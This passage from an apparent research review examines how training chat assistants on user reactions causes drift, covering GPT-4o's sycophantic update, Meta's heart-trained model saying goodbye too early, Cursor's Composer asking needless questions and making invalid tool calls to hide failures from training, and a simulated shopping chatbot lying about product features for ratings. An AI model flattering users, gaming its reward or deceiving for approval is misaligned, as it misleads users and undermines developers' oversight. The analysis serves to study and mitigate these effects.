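These findings apply to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its recommendations to reduce harmful content. The viewing histories came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into a few days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also count the gap between the real viewer and the recommendations as the viewer's own preference, but earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference. On X, the algorithm's influence persisted in this way, through the accounts users had chosen to follow.

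In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied real viewers instead. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations. For some people, two of the recommendations agreed with the previous video and two disagreed, while for others, three agreed and one disagreed.

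The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos people chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Choosing at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so most of the change probably came from which videos were offered. Political attitudes barely changed. The only significant effects on policy views were changes of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the same experiment. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, which also had little effect on their attitudes.

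Slanted recommendations had mixed effects on time spent. In one experiment, they kept moderates who had started with a liberal video on the site 7.3 minutes longer. In another, they made moderates who had started with a conservative video leave 4.9 minutes sooner. Both differences are large compared with the average visit of 23 minutes. Showing people more of the same doesn't reliably keep them watching, and it can make them leave sooner if they didn't like the first video.

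A single-session study can't rule out effects that build up over months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. It reports that alternative rankings can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement, so ranking can affect people's attitudes.

None of these field studies compared a recommender that retrains on its own data with one that doesn't. They changed what people saw, or tracked how recommendations responded to a changed history, while the company continued its usual retraining. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of the research, since field studies are short and depend on platforms' policies, while simulations can run for any length of time but their results depend on the researchers' assumptions. The evidence that repeated retraining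 compounds an effect therefore comes from simulations. The field evidence shows that such compounding, if it happens, hasn't produced the dramatic changes in attitudes that many people feared.

### Which findings carry over to chatbots

Recommenders usually optimize engagement openly. The gap that Milli and colleagues found between engagement and stated preferences is therefore most relevant to a company that rewards continued use of its chatbot, whether on purpose or as a side effect of a filter. The size of the gap on Twitter doesn't indicate how large it would be for chatbots, because political tweets and chatbot replies provoke people in different ways. The problem of missing reactions can arise even without an engagement objective.

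A recommender also chooses among items that people have made, while a chat model writes its own responses, which could make its feedback loop stronger. If Twitter's ranking favors angry tweets, people still have to write them, and they may take a while to learn what gets attention. Training can directly change what a chat model writes. But a chatbot's user usually picks the topic. A recommender can replace a lecture with a celebrity clip, but a chatbot that changed the subject when asked about taxes would soon lose its users. Drift in a chatbot is therefore more likely to appear in how it answers than in what it talks about, and studies of narrowing interests provide little evidence about that kind of drift.

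Most recommenders keep a separate profile of each user, whereas a chat model uses the same weights for everyone. The reassuring result about YouTube's sidebar may therefore not hold for habits stored in a chat model's weights. The sidebar changed within about 30 videos because the bot's viewing history had changed. A chatbot can adapt similarly to what a user has just written or to its memory of earlier conversations. But if training has made cliffhangers common, one user who ignores them won't change the weights, and the habit may persist until the company trains a new model.

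Sharing the same weights across all users can also weaken a feedback loop. A recommender can show outrage only to people who respond to it, but a chatbot with a crude habit shows it to everyone, including users who dislike it and press thumbs down. This protection fails if the model learns to tell users apart, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

Chatbots are also retrained less often. Chaney and colleagues retrained their simulated recommenders 90 times, which would take seven and a half years at Meta's pace of about one release a month. Users can change much faster, because they may have hundreds of conversations with the same version. In the experiment on X, people's choices about whom to follow kept affecting their feeds, which suggests how such changes might last. A chatbot's saved memories or a user's favorite characters could have a similar effect, though none of these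 studies tested this.

Finally, chat models are also trained for other goals, such as solving math problems, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Data for these goals can act as anchor data for the kinds of prompts it covers. The recommenders simulated by Jiang and colleagues and by Chaney and colleagues had no comparable data, so on those prompts a chat model that started with the same bias would probably drift more slowly than they did.

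## Assistants trained on user reactions

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each trained a deployed assistant on users' reactions without making conversation length a target. Each assistant picked up a habit that could lengthen or shorten conversations. OpenAI staff said their model became too eager to continue conversations. Meta's assistant started saying goodbye too soon, and Cursor's assistant asked questions instead of writing code.

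### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with several rewards at once, some for whether a reply is correct or safe and others for whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

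A new reward can do this even if nobody touches the primary one. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total with thumbs weighted 20% | Total with thumbs weighted 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The frank reply scores higher when user reactions make up 20% of the reward, but the flattering reply scores higher when they make up 30%. Reinforcement learning keeps making the higher-scoring reply more likely, so a modest change in the reward weights can produce a very different model.

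Other accounts also blame the weight given to user ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that teams at OpenAI reached the same conclusion after examining the update's components. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison that removes only the thumbs reward, so it's unknown how much that reward contributed.

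OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company adjusted the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

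The A/B test results were favorable, but ChatGPT's most vocal users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The test results and the complaints could both be accurate, because an average rating can rise while a minority comes to hate the product. People who rate one pleasant reply at a time also may not notice that every idea gets the same praise.

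### What return visits had to do with it

OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests, along with ratings and side-by-side preferences, but doesn't say how much they counted in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, give usage patterns a larger role. They report that by then the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers built many versions of the update, used intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow them to a handful, and tested those on users. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

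The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics took priority, and HH became the April update.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence that training on reactions made a major assistant engagement-seeking. It goes beyond sycophancy because it includes more frequent return visits and a specific complaint about prolonging conversations. But it relies on employees' recollections and a few testers' judgment. Neither OpenAI nor the Times published how much return visits increased or any figures on conversation length.

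OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That may often be true, and HH could have been more useful in some ways. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025) reports that an internal shift toward one-click feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and significantly raised daily users. A blog post by ziyunli with the same title quotes the article's description of the method, which used people's choices between pairs of replies that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so greater intelligence probably doesn't explain the extra use. Clearer or friendlier writing might, and that could be a real benefit that science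 tests miss.

If these accounts are right, return visits influenced OpenAI's choice among finished versions of the April update, even if they weren't part of the training reward. That is a loose form of the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. Suppose the return rates of five versions are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The highest of the five will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If return rates have a correlation of 0.5 with an eager, flattering style, the version with the highest return rate will also be, on average, 0.58 standard deviations above the mean on that style. A company that built its next set of versions on the chosen one could repeat that increase with each release.

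Some evidence suggests that the sycophancy built up over more than one release. OpenAI went back to a March version known as GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The reward added in April therefore can't have been the only cause. It may have amplified a tendency that earlier training on user signals had already produced, but this is only a guess because OpenAI changed so many things between versions.

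Opposing forces stopped HH within days, which counts against the fourth premise, that nothing cancels the drift. But the pressure toward engagement continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman later told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the Journal reports.

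### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta has published much more detail about a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to write replies that users would mark with a heart. Users can leave this "Love reaction" by pressing and holding a reply, but they do so for only about 0.1% of replies.

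The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. As a proxy for long-term satisfaction they used retention, counting a user as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. These figures control for several other factors, such as how many prompts the user wrote that day, but they are still correlations. The researchers chose hearts partly on this basis, so a measure of engagement influenced their choice of reward, although retention was not part of the reward itself.

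Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of positive examples to 10%. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. They also used it to score ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model on a fixed set of prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rates that Meta had seen in A/B tests. But the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

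They then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training pushed it toward the one that scored highest on the relevant reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three resulting models, and each model answered at least a million prompts.

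| Measure | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The larger gain raised the number of hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger one. Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent, but a single enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater. After correcting for this, the larger gain would probably still be statistically significant, but the smaller one might not be.

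The two models trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks than the baseline, but their replies were about the same length. Both ended replies with a follow-up question, such as an offer of further help, about half as often as the baseline. In one example, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When users typed gibberish, the model with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

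#### Why hearts rewarded endings

Users often leave a heart to end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If the next model simply imitated the replies that got hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" would double each round under the selection rule for filters, from 0.72% to 1.4% and then 2.8%. Meta's method was more complicated, so the match with its final figure is partly a coincidence, but the increase is about as large as one would expect from the preference in the data.

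This case shows that training on user approval does not necessarily make conversations longer. The model made fewer closing offers of help, which are among the most familiar ways for a chatbot to invite another turn. Meta's reward favored replies without these offers because people tend to show affection when they are about to leave. The reward model didn't learn to distinguish replies that come at a good ending from replies that cause an ending, so training produced farewells at the wrong time.

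The model learned to end conversations even though hearts were chosen as a signal for their correlation with retention. That correlation compares users, while training compares replies. People who give hearts on their first day may like the assistant more, or use emojis more, and would probably return whether or not it said goodbye. The implied effect on retention is also small. A rise of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate of hearts. Even if hearts caused people to return, and the regression measured hearts per reply, going from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

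Han and colleagues didn't report how long conversations lasted or how many users came back, so the experiment shows a change in the model's behavior but not in engagement. Conversation length also matters for the main result, because Meta counted hearts per reply. If 1% of conversations ended with a heart and users left none earlier, conversations of ten replies would have a rate of 0.1% per reply. Shortening them to 7.8 replies would raise the rate to 0.128%, a 28% gain, with no more hearts per conversation. Shorter conversations could therefore account for part of the reported gain, but probably not all of it, since the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone would matter most.

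Shorter conversations aren't necessarily good for users either. The helpfulness score fell by about 16% in the model with the most weight on hearts. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind. The reply the reward model scored higher offered encouragement and a list of resources, and didn't end with a question. The baseline's question might have helped more if the user wanted to talk.

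### Cursor's model and its clarifying questions

Cursor retrains far more often than either company. Its coding model, Composer, edits programmers' files and runs commands for them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a retraining cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version.

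At that pace, the 22 rounds in Hardt's example with strong model influence would take less than five days, compared with almost two years at Meta's. The comparison is loose because each of Cursor's cycles makes a small adjustment to an existing model. Still, a company that retrains several times a day has much less time to notice drift before it compounds.

The short cycle also has an advantage, because nearly all the data comes from the model in training. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Replies also came 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users. None of these measures rewards a longer conversation, and fewer complaints would normally make one shorter.

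Nevertheless, Composer learned the habit mentioned earlier, asking clarifying questions to avoid penalties for bad edits. Asking is sensible up to a point. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. If p is the chance that an edit is good,

average score of an edit = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The model then does better by asking when p is below 50% and editing when p is above 50%. If a bad edit loses 3 points instead, the threshold rises to 75%.

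That reversal never happened under Cursor's reward. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the reward function that they don't explain. A reward that only subtracts points for bad edits would behave this way, since asking a question would score at least as well as the best possible edit. Composer's editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

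An earlier flaw had a similar origin. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor used to discard training examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Asking needless questions was engagement-seeking because each one added a turn before the programmer got any code, although the extra turn itself earned no reward. This is the best example from a deployed product of how the argument's premises can come true by accident. The reward favored a reply that led to another message over one that could finish the task, and the habit grew as training continued. This didn't require people to enjoy longer conversations. The fourth premise failed because Cursor was watching a measure that revealed the problem.

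Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users want to get things done. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. The clarifying questions show how much this argument depends on that condition. Programmers may well have found the questions annoying, but answering one isn't the same as complaining, and their reactions didn't stop the decline before the company intervened.

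### How people rate conversations they may later regret

The three companies learned from reactions that users gave within hours or days. Users may change their minds later, once they have acted on what an assistant told them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude.

The study examined "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Examples include Claude confirming that a user is under surveillance, declaring a user's partner toxic, or writing every message a user sends to a romantic interest. A language model rated each conversation from none to severe on each of the three dimensions, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of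 the time.

Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same labels to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three dimensions, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Training directly on these ratings would probably reward some of the behavior that led to them, as training on simulated ratings did in Williams and colleagues' study.

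The pattern partly reversed when the conversation contained signs that harm had happened. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have made judgments or taken actions that weren't their own. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then written that they instantly regretted it. But ratings stayed above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

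The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used regret as one sign of a harmful action, so good ratings for those conversations would be surprising. The reversal also doesn't show how often people come to regret such advice, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so. The high ratings have other possible explanations too. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations also aren't typical, and Anthropic notes that they probably overrepresent both very good and very bad experiences.

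Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies would favor disempowering ones, as users appeared to. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 3,600 candidate prompts and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each prompt 32 times, and the reward model selected from increasingly large sets of these answers. If it favored disempowering replies, their share among the selected answers should have risen as the sets grew, but the share barely changed in either direction. A reward model with broader training therefore didn't reproduce the bias in the raw ratings, but it didn't discourage the behavior either. The prompts were artificial and the labels noisy, so the test could have missed a small preference.

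The study didn't measure engagement, but some of its descriptions suggest how disempowerment and engagement could occur together. In one group of conversations, people asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent the suggested text and returned straight away for the next instruction, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Each complete answer created the need for another, so Claude didn't need hooks such as cliffhangers to bring them back. A filter that detects only hooks would miss this pattern, and so would user ratings, because people got exactly what they asked for each time.

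Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A feedback loop might produce this pattern, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models improved, people may also have complained less about basic errors, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of what they rated.

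### What earns a reaction, and when it comes

The direction of drift depends first on which replies earn the reaction. ChatGPT users gave thumbs up to agreeable replies, which apparently brought people back. Meta's users gave hearts to warm replies too, but especially to farewells. The habits these two signals encouraged would affect conversation length in opposite ways, though the signals are so similar that a company might treat them as interchangeable. The same button can also mean different things in different products. When Meta trained its AI characters, thumbs up clustered near the end of conversations, much as hearts did, and OpenAI hasn't said when ChatGPT users tend to press theirs.

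Timing matters because training credits a reaction to the reply just before it. A reward given when the work is done encourages a model to finish, sometimes too early, as with Meta's goodbyes, while a penalty at that point encourages it to put off finishing, as with Composer's questions. Reactions favor good endings only if they depend on whether the user got what they wanted, and neither a heart nor the absence of a complaint reliably shows that.

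How a company adds up the reactions can also decide the matter. Suppose that replies in long and short conversations are equally good.

| When users react positively | Counting reactions per reply favors | Counting reactions per conversation favors |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | Short conversations | Neither |
| Equally often after every reply | Neither | Long conversations |

If each reply has a 0.1% chance of a heart, a conversation of ten replies collects twice as many hearts on average as one of five, even though no single reply was better received. Counting hearts per user per week would similarly reward return visits. An engineer who switched from one count to another for convenience could change what the model learns about ending a conversation.

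Different stages of development can also work against each other. Han and colleagues noted that goodbyes might earn more hearts in the short term but conflict with long-term engagement, and they list retention among the signals they want to explore next. A company that trained on hearts but chose among finished versions by return visits, as OpenAI reportedly did, might never release the version that says goodbye most often.

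## Changes to data and reward that limit the drift

The fourth premise is that nothing offsets the drift. User complaints led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o's April update within days, and Cursor's monitoring caught the needless questions, but both behaviors had already reached users. A company can also change its training data or reward to limit the drift before it reaches users.

Most tests of changes to data and reward have measured their effect on sycophancy, reward hacking, or model collapse (the decline in quality when successive models train on their own output). A change that reduces one of these problems may not reduce engagement-seeking, which can spread through fluent, accurate and popular replies. The strongest evidence for a change is a result from a deployed chat system, followed by a result from a real recommender, then a simulation (including laboratory retraining without real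 users), then theory alone.

### Anchor data and old data

Keeping old data is the best-tested measure against model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories of the same size. In one version, the new stories replaced the old ones before the next model trained from scratch. In the other, the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals.

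When each round's synthetic stories replaced the earlier training data, error on the original kind of story rose round after round at every model size, from 9 million to 125 million parameters. Error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the earlier data instead. Adding stories also gave the models more data, so the researchers tried replacement with increasingly large sets of purely synthetic stories. Error still rose, though more slowly, which suggests that the original stories mattered as well as the amount of data. For image models trained on faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

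In a simple regression model, the difference comes from how much error each round adds. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount, so the total after n rounds is n times the first round's error. If the data accumulates, the newest data is 1/n of the pool in round n and adds about 1/n² as much error as the first round did. The total is then about 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first round's error, which stays below about 1.65 times that error however many rounds there are.

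Later work suggests that synthetic data can still limit a model's quality. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can bring in so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. These results are compatible with the original finding, because bounded error can still be high.

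None of the story-writing models had users, so nothing favored one kind of story over another. With selection, keeping old data slows the drift but doesn't stop it. In the earlier length-weighted loop, if the company keeps every round's data and the starting pool is as large as one round's additions, hooks reach 21% after ten rounds instead of 86.5%. They pass 50% after a little more than 200 rounds.

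Adding fresh anchor data every round works better, and Hardt shows that the share of fresh data can shrink over time, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose a model imitates unfiltered data in which the fresh share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. After nine rounds, a tenth of the original gap between the model and the anchor source remains, and the gap eventually vanishes. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size.

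Ferbach and colleagues tested anchor data with selection. When they repeated their image experiment with real pictures making up two-thirds of the training data, the ten classes stayed roughly even. The classifier's confidence, which was the hidden reward, still rose before leveling off. Their analysis also implies a useful ceiling. Picking the best of K drafts can multiply a habit's share by at most K, so if picks make up a share s of the training data,

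highest possible share = anchor source's share × (1 − s) / (1 − s × K)

If 10% of the training data are replies picked from sets of four drafts and the rest are anchor replies, a hook found in 10% of anchor replies can appear in at most 15% of the model's replies. With 20% picks, the limit rises to 40%, and at 25% the formula gives no limit.

Wei and colleagues made the test harder by letting simulated users' tastes drift toward whatever the model produced. Without real data, when users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes grew from about 10% of the model's output to over 95% in 20 rounds. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to even, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats.

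The choice of anchor data matters as well as the amount. In another run, Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When real data made up half the mix and was spread evenly over all classes, these four ended up at 6% to 8%, all below the target. When real data made up only a third but was chosen with those classes in mind, they stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%. This result and the weak effect of general safety data in the therapy simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that a company worried about hooks would need anchor data with complete, hook-free answers to the kinds of prompts where hooks work.

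These are image experiments, mostly with a single run per setting. The theorem behind them offers little practical assurance, although the experiments did far better than it guarantees. At the settings Wei and colleagues used, it guarantees a single endpoint only if user-selected data makes up less than one part in ten billion.

A company's logs may also include text from other companies' models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, proved that two models training on each other's output still stabilize if both use enough real data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) also found that real data stabilizes retraining. However, Zhang and colleagues showed that selecting more of one model's data by human preference can leave that model less aligned with its own users, because the selection also affects the other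 model, whose output the first model trains on.

### Weights for conversations and users

A company that gives long conversations extra weight can stop. But giving every conversation equal weight has the opposite bias, as the earlier example of averaging within conversations showed.

A better rule, suggested by the mathematics of imitation, is to let a reply's weight depend only on what came before it. Such a weight is the same for every possible reply to a given prompt, so it cancels out. A company could halve the weight of every reply after the tenth turn without favoring or penalizing hooks. This would also slow the spread of habits from late turns to early ones. In the earlier example of that spread, it would lower the blended rate of hooks from 14% to 11.4%.

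Giving each user equal weight addresses a different problem, the influence of heavy users. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, it would have cut the share of the two heaviest users from 48% to 11%. But equal weights don't correct for who has already left. In the earlier retention example, equal numbers of people who enjoy hooks and people who dislike them joined, but those who enjoy them came to outnumber the others by two to one. If those who enjoy hooks also rate replies twice as often, their ratings outnumber the others' by four to one, and equal weights reduce that ratio only to two to one.

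| How the company weights ratings | Approval of hooks | Approval of an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equally per rating | 54% | 48% |
| Equally per user | 50% | 48% |
| In proportion to who joined | 45% | 48% |

Only the last method favors the ordinary reply. It requires the company to estimate how likely each kind of user is to stay, and it assumes that the opinions of users who left should count.

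Little direct evidence supports any of these weights. The closest comes from Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete study, in which giving extra weight to badly served users improved retention in a simulated loop. Meta's cap on each character's share of its training sample shows that such limits are practical, but Meta hasn't reported how the cap affects engagement.

### Random exploration and exposure correction

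Sending a small share of users a randomly chosen draft would show how people react to replies that the system would otherwise never choose, though some of those replies would be worse. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated recommenders, exploration usually slowed the narrowing of users' interests, but a little random noise sped it up.

Exposure correction adjusts for how often the system showed each item. In its simplest form, it divides an item's weight by the chance that the system would show it. For a chatbot, a company could compare the current model with a fixed earlier one:

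weight = probability of the reply under the earlier model / probability under the current model

In the length-weighted loop, the share of hooks rises from 10% to 14.3% in the first round. The current model then uses hooks more often than the original did, so each hook gets a smaller weight in the second round, and the share stays at 14.3% in that round and all later ones. The correction removes the compounding in the third premise but leaves the preference for longer conversations in place.

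The weights can be very noisy. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 2% difference on each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 52. A few unusual replies could then dominate training, and capping the weights would bring back some of the bias. Weighting also can't correct for replies that the current model never writes. The preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues supports the approach, but only in simulation.

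### Limits on distance from a reference model

Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from a reference model. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference

KL divergence is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of how much more likely each reply has become. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

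reference probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose β is 1 and a hook adds 0.1 to the reward. Training can then raise the odds of a hook by at most 10.5%, however long it runs. If 10% of replies had hooks before training, at most 10.9% would have them afterward.

This limit holds over many rounds only if the reference stays the same. If each new version is compared with the one before, every round can raise the odds of the habit by another 10.5%. The habit can then reach 23% of replies after ten rounds and 69% after thirty, even though each release changes it only a little. Ferbach and colleagues found a similar result for imitation, where t rounds of copying users' favorites from a very large set of drafts have the same effect as one penalized run with β equal to 1/t.

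The penalty also doesn't distinguish bad changes from good ones. If a model goes from using a hook in 10% of replies to using one in all of them, the KL divergence can be only 2.3 per reply (the natural logarithm of 10). A useful change in how it solves hard problems might be penalized more. Han and colleagues used a KL penalty in Meta's experiment with heart reactions, and the share of replies containing "bye" still roughly quadrupled. All three of their models had the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much larger the increase would have been without it.

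### Combining, constraining and correcting rewards

That experiment is also the best published test of balancing user reactions against other rewards. At the lower weight on hearts, Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" was still almost three times as common as in the baseline. Before training, they also made sure that their reward model had little tendency to favor longer or shorter replies, and average length then changed by no more than 2%. A company could check its reward model for a correlation with conversation length in the same way, but it would have to know which behaviors to check for, and Meta had not anticipated the goodbyes.

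Han and colleagues suggest a stricter method, which they haven't tested. Training would optimize for hearts only among replies that score high on helpfulness, instead of adding the rewards together. These invented scores illustrate how that might affect hooks.

| Reply | Helpfulness | User reaction | Sum | Passes a helpfulness minimum of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | Yes |
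| Complete answer with a needless offer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 | Yes |
| Cliffhanger | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.45 | No |

Adding the scores favors the cliffhanger. The minimum excludes it, but training then favors the needless offer, because the offer doesn't make the answer less helpful. Such a constraint should discourage hooks that withhold something but do little about those that only add something.

Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested this against a bias that tended to accompany good replies. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its growth slowed in the fourth round and had largely stopped by the fifth. The method took effect late because it depends on the bias being common. Once nearly every reply has the bias, both replies in a comparison usually have it, so the reward model no longer learns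 from the comparison to prefer it. The quality of replies also improved more slowly in the fifth round. A company that relied on this method might see a bias spread to nearly every reply before its growth slowed.

Cursor's fix is the strongest evidence from a deployed product that a company can reverse a habit that prolongs conversations, provided it has a measure that reveals the problem and a reward it can fix. Cursor could track the share of requests that ended in an edit, but ordinary chat has no equally clear measure.

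### Filtering with judge models

A judge model that removes hooks from the training data could in principle work even if it misses most of them. In the length-weighted loop, hooks have a 1.5-fold advantage each round, so removing more than a third of them, and no ordinary replies, would make them less common. But the hooks the judge misses keep their full advantage, so subtle hints that more could be said might replace obvious hooks, much as dissuasion replaced lies in the booking simulation.

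Williams and colleagues, who ran that simulation, also found that combining two improvements to the judge, a finer harm scale and the use of rejected conversations as bad examples, worked no better than using either alone. Han and colleagues tried a lightweight safety classifier on Meta's heart data, saw only marginal gains and decided against major filtering. Neither team used its judge or classifier to detect attempts to prolong a conversation.

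### Ratings given after the consequences are known

Users usually rate a conversation before they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens if raters learn the outcome first. In its main setting, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see each product's features. If the shopper rates the chatbot right after the conversation, the chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that the television has 8K resolution.

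Hindsight simulation adds a step before a rater judges a shopper's conversation with a chatbot. A language model simulates what the shopper buys and then discovers about the product, and the rater takes this into account. The simulated outcome depends on the product's actual features, so the chatbot can't improve it by making false claims. Even an inaccurate simulator helps, provided its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

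Liang and colleagues scored the true value of each decision as follows:

- buying nothing: 0
- buying a product without the required feature: −1
- buying a suitable product: the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid

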